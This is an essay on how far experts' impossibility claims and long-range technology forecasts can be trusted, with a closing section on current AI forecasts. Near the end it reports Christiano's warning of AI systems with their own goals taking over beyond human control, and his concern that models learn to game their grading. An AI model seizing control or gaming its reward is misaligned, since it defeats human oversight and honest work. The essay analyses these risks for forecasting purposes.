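Some lists draw general lessons from their examples. Quartz, for instance, concludes that experts tend to be right about the direction of change and wrong about its pace, form and uses. A collection of failures can show how some experts went wrong, but not what experts tend to get right or wrong.

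Many famous wrong predictions aren't impossibility claims. Scientific American's *Use It Better* warns that it is especially risky to predict that something won't happen or isn't possible, but most of its examples are about what people would buy or which companies would survive. The film executive Darryl Zanuck thought in 1946 that people would tire of television, and several journalists thought Apple was finished. The closest to an impossibility claim is from T. A. M. Craven, a US communications commissioner, who said in 1961 that there was "practically no chance" of satellites improving telephone or broadcasting services inside the country. He was talking about how satellites would be used rather than what engineers could build.

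### Watson's five computers

The same article repeats one of the best-known quotations in computing, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers," and attributes it to Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, in 1943.

Watson probably never said it. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reports that no speech or document supports the quotation. The earliest known mention is a 1986 message on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and the message may have copied it from a newspaper. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson calls the quotation "probably apocryphal", and Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, also doubts it. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Maney checked about half a dozen similar quotations from the technology industry and found only one genuine.

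The quotation likely comes from a remark by Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., at IBM's stockholders' meeting on 28 April 1953. According to IBM's account, which Freakonomics cites from *The Yale Book of Quotations*, the company had shown its plans for the IBM 701 to about 20 possible customers. It expected five orders and got 18. If this is the source, later writers changed the speaker, the date and the meaning, since Watson Jr. was reporting that one model had sold better than expected.

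Scientific American warns readers that there is no evidence that Bill Gates said 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, but it prints Watson's line without a similar warning.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Other writers use a few failed predictions to support a more careful argument. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord says that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it "but not to bet our lives against it". His three main cases also appear in Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

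In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". By Ord's account, the next morning the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 Fermi oversaw the first one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and they both flew in 1903.

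Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion than Ord. He thinks that someone who calls a technology fifty years away usually means "I don't see how to do the thing". An expert can feel that way whether the technology is fifty years away or two, so the forecast is very weak evidence of the date. He adds that a technology arrives when the best-informed people can build it, while most experts judge from their own, more ordinary knowledge and from how hard the work is with today's tools. He estimated that in machine learning, one graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole field had been able to do five years earlier.

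He also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that artificial general intelligence was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on common sense, much as "pen" does in Bar-Hillel's example. A few months later a new method reached about 70%, so the second claim had not been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote.

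### Aird's reply

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird agreed with Ord's conclusion but thought the cases were weaker evidence than they seemed, partly because of details in Ord's footnotes.

In Rutherford's case, the "next morning" was no coincidence, because his pessimism had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had ruled out. There is also some debate about the exact timing and how much Szilard had worked out. Rutherford may not have been sincere, since one historical suggestion is that he saw a possible weapon and wanted to hide it.

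A commenter replied that a forecast that provokes its own refutation is an excellent example of how unpredictable technology is, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect. Aird conceded most of this. On the question of sincerity, Ord had already written that leading authorities' confident public statements would still be untrustworthy, whatever the motive. That is a good answer for people who have only the public statements, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how well experts judge such things in private.

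A better defence of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is that it was a fair judgement of every method known in 1933. Physicists then split atoms by firing particles at them, which was laborious and used far more energy than it released. Yudkowsky describes the remark as one about fission, but nobody discovered uranium fission until the end of 1938. The remark was still wrong as a forecast, and Rutherford's listeners had no easy way to tell whether he meant it as one.

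When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that this isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Aird points out that, given this estimate, Fermi may have been well calibrated and unlucky. His Brier score on this question would be 0.81, which is bad, but we would need many more of his forecasts to judge his calibration.

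One commenter replied that this makes little practical difference. If experts privately put the chance at 10% but call it "remote" in public, their listeners still can't tell whether a technology is close. The commenter also argued that Fermi's 10% shows how much he didn't know, since he was close to success and still thought failure far more likely. Aird answered that asking experts for a number will help if they estimate well but speak vaguely, but if they estimate badly, a precise number may mislead people further.

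Aird also assumed that most people would take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%. He may be wrong, because in the studies of such phrases readers put even "almost impossible" at 8%. Rabi's point doesn't depend on the wording, because even a 10% chance of an atomic bomb was a good reason to act in 1939.

The only evidence for Wilbur Wright's forecast is his own recollection, in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. Aird suggests that he may have invented the story to make his achievement more impressive, misremembered, or spoken in frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, to his brother, and nobody else could have relied on it. A commenter correctly objected that Aird had no evidence for any of these alternatives, but the brothers built another glider the next year, so Wilbur can't have taken his fifty-year forecast very seriously. The story gives some support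 to Yudkowsky's idea that success can feel far away to the people about to achieve it, but it is hardly any evidence about what experts say in public.

Ord also mentions a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away, but gives no examples. Aird searched for the first and last quotations in a similar list that Yudkowsky links to. The first seemed genuine, but he found the last only on other pages that repeated it as inspiration, with no source.

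Yudkowsky adds that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replied that those weapons came from a secret wartime programme, whereas AI research was, if anything, too open. A commenter doubted that it would stay open. The commenter seems to have been right, since a model that Anthropic was using internally found the fast 3SUM algorithm in 2026.

### How much a biased sample can prove

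Aird's more general objection is that the examples are subject to a selection effect. Ord and Yudkowsky probably searched for failed predictions or already remembered some. Aird notes that someone looking for four such cases would find them almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

A few cases can still disprove the belief that experts are never wrong when they call something impossible. Aird accepts that such cases would be very strong evidence that an expert's "impossible" is no guarantee, and Ord's argument requires little more than that. If 950 of 1,000 impossibility claims hold, one in 20 fails, which is far too many for anyone whose life depends on such a claim.

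To show that "fifty years away" carries almost no information about when a technology will arrive, Yudkowsky would have to compare how often experts say it when a technology is near with how often they say it when it is far off. He agrees that people also said flight was decades away when it really was decades away. His examples show that experts sometimes say it when a technology is near, but not that they say it equally often when it is far off.

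Some commenters thought the sample was more informative than Aird allowed. One argued that someone who has no idea how heavy a gram is would learn a great deal about the weight of jelly babies by weighing just one. Aird agreed that a single example can be this informative, but only if it is chosen at random.

Another commenter argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small set. If history contains about 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise. This avoids the selection effect, but it estimates how often important technologies arrive unexpectedly, not how often experts are wrong when they say "impossible". If experts had dismissed 1,000 technologies and been wrong only about those two, the figure would still be 2%.

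Aird also wondered whether Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell kept using the same few unclear cases because clear ones are hard to find. Clear cases exist, such as McGrath and Solter's claim about cloning, which they made about their own field in a leading journal.

### Scoring forecasts in bulk

A researcher can avoid most of the selection effect by choosing a source first and then scoring every forecast in it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of this kind and found only a few, all with serious flaws. The old forecasts seldom included probabilities, and the forecasters often had little reason to care about accuracy. There was also usually no simple baseline, such as a continued trend, to show how hard the forecasts had been. He found most of the debate "purely anecdotal", with one side listing forecasts that look wise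 in hindsight and the other listing failures.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. The best-known study, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" They judged about 45% accurate. The top-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business. The lowest-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

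About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right. None of Albright's eight other fields, including biotechnology and agriculture, did better than about 50%. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising, so forecasters could extend the trend.

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list, which is ambiguous. But they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, for a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the first hundred were more likely than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45.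 Giving each a 50% chance would have earned a better score of 0.25.

Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, also commissioned a broader study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened close to the predicted date, which for a forecast ten years ahead meant within three years either way. By this standard, 35% succeeded overall, as did 37% of the technology forecasts. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later.

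Forecasts made by extrapolating figures succeeded 48% of the time, but those from panels of experts only 16%. This gap may be due more to one report than to experts in general, because nearly all of the experts' forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report that was full of vague wording. The report predicted, for instance, that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

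### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score predictions by people who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and had the research group Arb collect predictions from their non-fiction. *The track record of futurists seems fine* gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages below exclude ambiguous predictions.

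| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected vehicles to float a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

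Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He has an interest in that answer, because he argues that we should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. He admits that the line between "fine" and "bad" is subjective, and that most of the predictions had no date, so Arb had to fill one in. But he chose the writers fairly and published the misses along with the hits.

Dan Luu, a programmer and essayist, reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he could judge had a poor record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. Luu thinks most of them applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and didn't study their past mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a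 year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that the actual annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

Luu found better forecasters among people with deep knowledge of their industry, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft. He acknowledges that he picked them from memory, so a selection effect weakens this half of his argument.

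Karnofsky and Luu differ partly because they looked at different forecasters, but scorers also disagree about the same forecaster. An admirer of Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions (86%) as right or nearly right. Luu checked the list the admirer cited and got 7%. Karnofsky describes a separate project that scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and found about as many true as false.

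Gavin Leech, who worked on Arb's scoring, recalls often smirking at an old claim and then realising it had come true under another name. A strict scorer would mark such a claim wrong and a generous one would mark it right, so a hit rate means little unless we know how strict the scorer was and how hard the forecasts were.

### Claims that something cannot happen

Nearly all of these studies score predictions that something *will* happen. None of them samples claims that something *cannot* happen and counts how many held up, and there seems to be no published study that does.

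Someone who had declared in 1967 that none of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would arrive by 2000 would have been right about 55% of the time, but only about 20% of the time in computing. Experts choose which innovations to call impossible, so their claims may be much more accurate than this blanket rule or, in principle, less accurate.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to a test. It compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy and general technical expertise made little, which goes against Luu's conclusion about deep knowledge.

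Wise's result is a warning against assuming that a forecast of no change is always safe. But someone can predict that people will keep travelling by train without claiming that nobody can build an airliner. A forecast of no change can also fail because of prices or fashion, which have nothing to do with what is possible.

Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mainly because Caplan bets against other people's rash predictions and makes very cautious ones himself. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Both cases suggest that a person can be right very often by denying sufficiently dramatic claims.

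People who have read many old predictions disagree about whether pessimism or optimism is the more common mistake. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, suggests, only as an impression, that educated opinion has almost always "massively" underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists judged feasibility well but expected things too soon. It adds that a systematic survey would be useful but expensive. A commenter, citing a book on failed predictions, replied that excessive optimism was more common.

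A proper study would have to choose its sources in advance, for example every issue of certain journals over certain years, and record each impossibility claim before anyone looked up the outcome. A hundred claims would be enough for a rough answer. If five failed, the true failure rate would probably lie between 2% and 11%. The researchers would also need to separate the kinds of claim, because a journal that regularly dismissed perpetual-motion machines could have a very low failure rate from those easy claims alone.

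Yudkowsky's question to the panel is another way to get an unbiased sample, because he asked for the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. He got only two claims, but others could ask the same question every year and record the answers.

The main obstacle to studying old texts has been the labor involved. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried giving part of the work to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In one newspaper article by Asimov, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. The trial was very small and didn't cover collecting the texts, which was the slowest part of the job.

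## How much an expert's verdict should change a forecast

Nobody has measured how often impossibility claims fail, but a forecaster can still treat one as fallible evidence. It should change the forecast only to the extent that experts are more likely to call a technology impossible when it won't arrive than when it will.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and experts call such technologies impossible 30% of the time when they do arrive and 60% of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio for a verdict of "impossible" is then 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

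Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 will arrive, and experts will have dismissed 30 of them. The other 900 won't arrive, and experts will have dismissed 540 of those. So 30 of the 570 dismissed technologies arrive, and the verdict has cut the chance from 10% to about 5%. A quicker way to get the same answer is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Halving those odds gives 1 to 18, or a chance of about 5%. If experts dismissed only 6 of the 100 technologies that arrive, the ratio would be 0.1, the odds would fall to 1 to 90, and the chance would be about 1%.

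| Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance becomes | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (an endorsement) | 18% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% |

All of these inputs are assumed, so the arithmetic can't establish the actual ratio. It does show that a person who goes from 10% to 1% on an expert's word must believe experts are about ten times as likely to dismiss a technology that won't arrive as one that will. Yudkowsky's view that "fifty years away" is almost no evidence about the date amounts to a ratio near 1.

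A high success rate doesn't imply a strong likelihood ratio. In the first example, 95% of the impossibility claims hold, but someone who dismissed all 1,000 technologies without thinking would be right 90% of the time. The same caution applies to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's well-known analysis of 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, mostly on politics and economics. According to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't. These figures show overconfidence, but they don't give the likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often the events happened overall. *Long range subjective probability*, which draws on the same data, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

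### What should move the ratio

How much an expert's verdict should change a forecast depends mostly on the reason the expert gives. If a theorem rules out every way of building a technology, the technology won't arrive, so the main doubt is whether the theorem applies. A forecaster who is 90% sure that it applies should cut a 10% chance to about 1%, because the technology is possible only in the remaining 10% of cases. There is almost no such doubt about Turing's halting theorem, but there was a lot about the proofs that protein folding is NP-hard, because they concerned the hardest possible sequences and biologists wanted to predict how natural ones fold.

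The claim that no known method works is much weaker evidence against a technology arriving within twenty years than within two. Many technologies have no working method twenty years before they arrive, but by two years before, somebody has usually started on the method that will succeed. A failed experiment is evidence of intermediate strength, and its weight depends on how many different methods people have tried. McGrath and Solter's mouse experiments should have greatly lowered forecasts for cloning with the kind of egg they used, but only slightly lowered forecasts for cloning in general.

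An expert who doesn't know the method that eventually succeeds would dismiss the technology whether or not that method was going to work. Bar-Hillel knew the translation programs of 1960 as well as anyone, but he left learning machines out of his assessment. His verdict was therefore strong evidence about hand-written rules but hardly any evidence about neural networks.

A verdict can also be irrelevant to a forecast because of the standard of quality it applies. Gilbert's claim that nobody will make an exact copy of an extinct animal is well founded, but it should barely change a forecast about hairy elephants. A speaker who is likely to raise the standard each time a machine meets it will say "they still can't really do it" whatever happens, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

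It is harder to adjust for an expert's interests. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares researchers' forecasts for their own trials with the results. On average, they gave their trials a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, but only 13.4% did. They gave them a 59.6% chance of meeting the main scientific goal, but only 43.3% did. Their Brier score on that goal was 0.25, no better than if they had forecast 50% every time.

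But the forecasts were still informative. Given one trial that met its scientific goal and one that missed, the researchers would have rated the successful one higher about 77% of the time. So lowering an interested party's numbers makes more sense than ignoring them. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, as with the laboratory director who admitted that his own field exaggerated.

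### What people hear in "remote chance"

A forecaster has to know what an expert's verdict means before deciding how much weight to give it, but the expert has often given a phrase instead of a number. Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which thousands of people put numbers on 19 such phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulates the answers of 5,174 respondents.

| Phrase | Median answer | Range, leaving out the lowest and highest tenths |
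|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1% to 10% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |

Two people who hear "a remote chance" may therefore think of probabilities that differ twentyfold. At least half of those who took the quiz put "a remote chance" at 5% or lower, so Aird was probably right that most people would take Fermi's "remote possibility" to mean less than 10%. In the older studies that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* pools, the average for "remote" is similar, at 7%.

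The phrase "realistic possibility" caused the most disagreement among the quiz-takers. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that it officially means 40% to 50% in Britain, but most quiz-takers gave it a higher probability. They were volunteers, mainly well educated, so the general public may disagree even more.

Experts in the same field can disagree just as widely about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some may consider even a 10% chance high when the result could kill someone. People who warn about other disasters may use words the same way, so their "high risk" may not mean "more likely than not".

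Publishing a key that translates probability words such as "unlikely" into numbers helps less than one might expect. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of presenting the US intelligence community's official probability scale to 924 people. Readers came much closer to the intended meanings only when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. It is simplest to ask the expert for a number.

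### When ten experts agree

If ten experts judged independently and each verdict had a ratio of 0.5, their ratios would multiply to about 0.001, and a 10% chance would fall to one in 9,000. Experts are rarely that independent. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, point out that they often have similar training and look at the same data. They give a formula from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, for how many independent experts a group of J is worth:

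n = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the correlation between any two experts, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. It averaged 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages. In some medical studies it was 0.76 to 0.79, and in economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96.

With a correlation of 0.60, ten experts count as about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand count as fewer than 1.7. As a rough guide, ten verdicts of impossibility therefore lower a 10% chance to between 3% and 4%. This gives the experts somewhat too little weight, because the formula concerns shared errors, and forecasts also agree when they are right.

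An eleventh expert of the same kind adds almost nothing to a forecast, and someone less accurate who has different information may add more. In 1984, for example, a sheep embryologist could have told a forecaster more about whether mammals could be cloned than another mouse specialist could.

### Today's doubts about AI

The most-quoted doubt about present AI comes from a survey that accompanied a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

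The headline is stronger than the researchers' answers. The median person in Kucharski's quiz took "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance, which is too high to call a dead end. The researchers also weren't asked when AGI would arrive, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect it in three years through a new idea.

The 76% figure may be weaker evidence than it seems. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose their topics. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on general intelligence drew a similar response, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 170 people. People with strong opinions were also probably more likely to answer.

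About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities. According to the report, academics don't develop the leading models because these are too big and expensive for them. Many respondents therefore knew the method in question mostly from outside, but they also had less to gain from optimism than the companies' staff.

Experts' reasons are more useful to a forecaster than their headline verdict. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel behind the report it covers saw in current systems: they plan poorly over long periods, don't keep learning, have no structured memory of past events, and have trouble with cause and effect. These weaknesses reflect methods that are still missing, and the report's chapter on AI with a body even says that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building such machines at human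 level.

That chapter also argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people share, and that an agent can get this common sense only by interacting with the world. Bar-Hillel and LeCun made similar claims about text, and language models have since learned a good deal of the knowledge it was said to lack. The argument may still hold for physical skills such as handling a wet plate, which are hard to describe in words.

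LeCun still considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to develop an alternative, so sceptics can have a financial interest in their forecasts too.

### Today's claims that AGI is near

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". Hassabis defines AGI as human-level ability across all kinds of thinking. He has also proposed a test in which a system that knows only the physics of 1911 must come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is much harder to meet than the definition, since hardly any human could pass it. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that his company still has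 several technical limits to overcome.

On 25 November, Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). He defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. His forecast has been unusually consistent and hasn't kept moving later as the years passed. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his average forecast at 2028.

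Hassabis and Legg should count as little more than one expert because they have worked together since 2010 and see the same unreleased models. Their employer also has a stake in the subject. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company now says AGI is close and has set up an institute to study what comes next.

The best argument for listening to company leaders anyway is their recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress and AI experts somewhat too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted in six months generally took six to 18. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also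 scored his own forecasts as too slow. Eighteen months is a short record, and it is weak evidence about whether the last missing abilities will come as easily.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems with goals of their own running things as humans do now, with anyone who wanted to stop them as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible, and lower if governments slow it down.

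A week later he described the risk for the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they could hardly compete with it or control it.

In explaining his estimate, the OpenAI board member said he was struck by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, so they learn to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The mathematical results are good evidence of rapid progress, but weaker evidence that a system could seize power, which would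 also take access to money, machines and people.

Christiano has interests on both sides. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on this danger, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen, he called on the AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, a pause that would be expensive for OpenAI.

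### Making the claims scorable

Neither the survey answer nor the takeover warning can be scored as it stands. The survey answer lacks a date, a quality bar and a way to tell scaling from a new method. A version that could be scored might run:

*By the end of 2030, no AI system will do the whole job of an experienced office worker for six months, to the employer's satisfaction, in at least nine of ten occupations drawn by lot, unless it relies on a method that nobody had published by March 2025. Three researchers named in advance will decide what counts as a new method. Probability: 80%.*

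The 80% figure comes from treating "unlikely" as a 20% chance, its usual value. The strongest reason for the claim is that people new to a job improve for months by doing it, while the systems the panel examined stopped learning when their training ended. Scaling has worked best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and programming, but much office work can't be judged until months later, if at all.

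The takeover warning has a stranger problem, because after a takeover there might be nobody left in a position to score it. Everyone who ever looks up the result is likely to find that it didn't happen, even if the risk was real. This is a selection effect, and the way around it is to score an earlier step:

*If no law or agreement between companies slows the training of more capable models before 16 November 2027, then by that date one AI system will outperform leading specialists on at least 95 of 100 kinds of work, from a list that both sides have accepted beforehand. Probability: one third.*

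The forecast applies only if nobody slows the training. Without that condition, a warning that persuaded people to act would count as a mistake. The strongest reason for the forecast is that AI already helps with AI research, so each improvement can speed up the next. Naam's argument that minds get harder to design may still apply, but companies also keep adding more and better hardware.

Both forecasts could come true, because a system that passed the second test might depend on a method that AI had discovered. This affects how much the survey should change a forecast about dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2029, made up of 20% for scaled-up current methods and 10% for something new. If the survey warrants a ratio of 0.5, the forecaster should halve only the 20%. After rescaling the probabilities to total 100%, the chance of AGI by that date is about 22%.

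Suppose DeepMind's founders would say "soon" 80% of the time if AGI were near and 50% of the time if it weren't. The ratio of those two figures is 1.6, which brings the chance back up to about 31%. These inputs are invented too, and someone who trusts either side more will get a different answer. With these figures, the two verdicts almost cancel, so the forecast depends mainly on the basis for the initial 30%.
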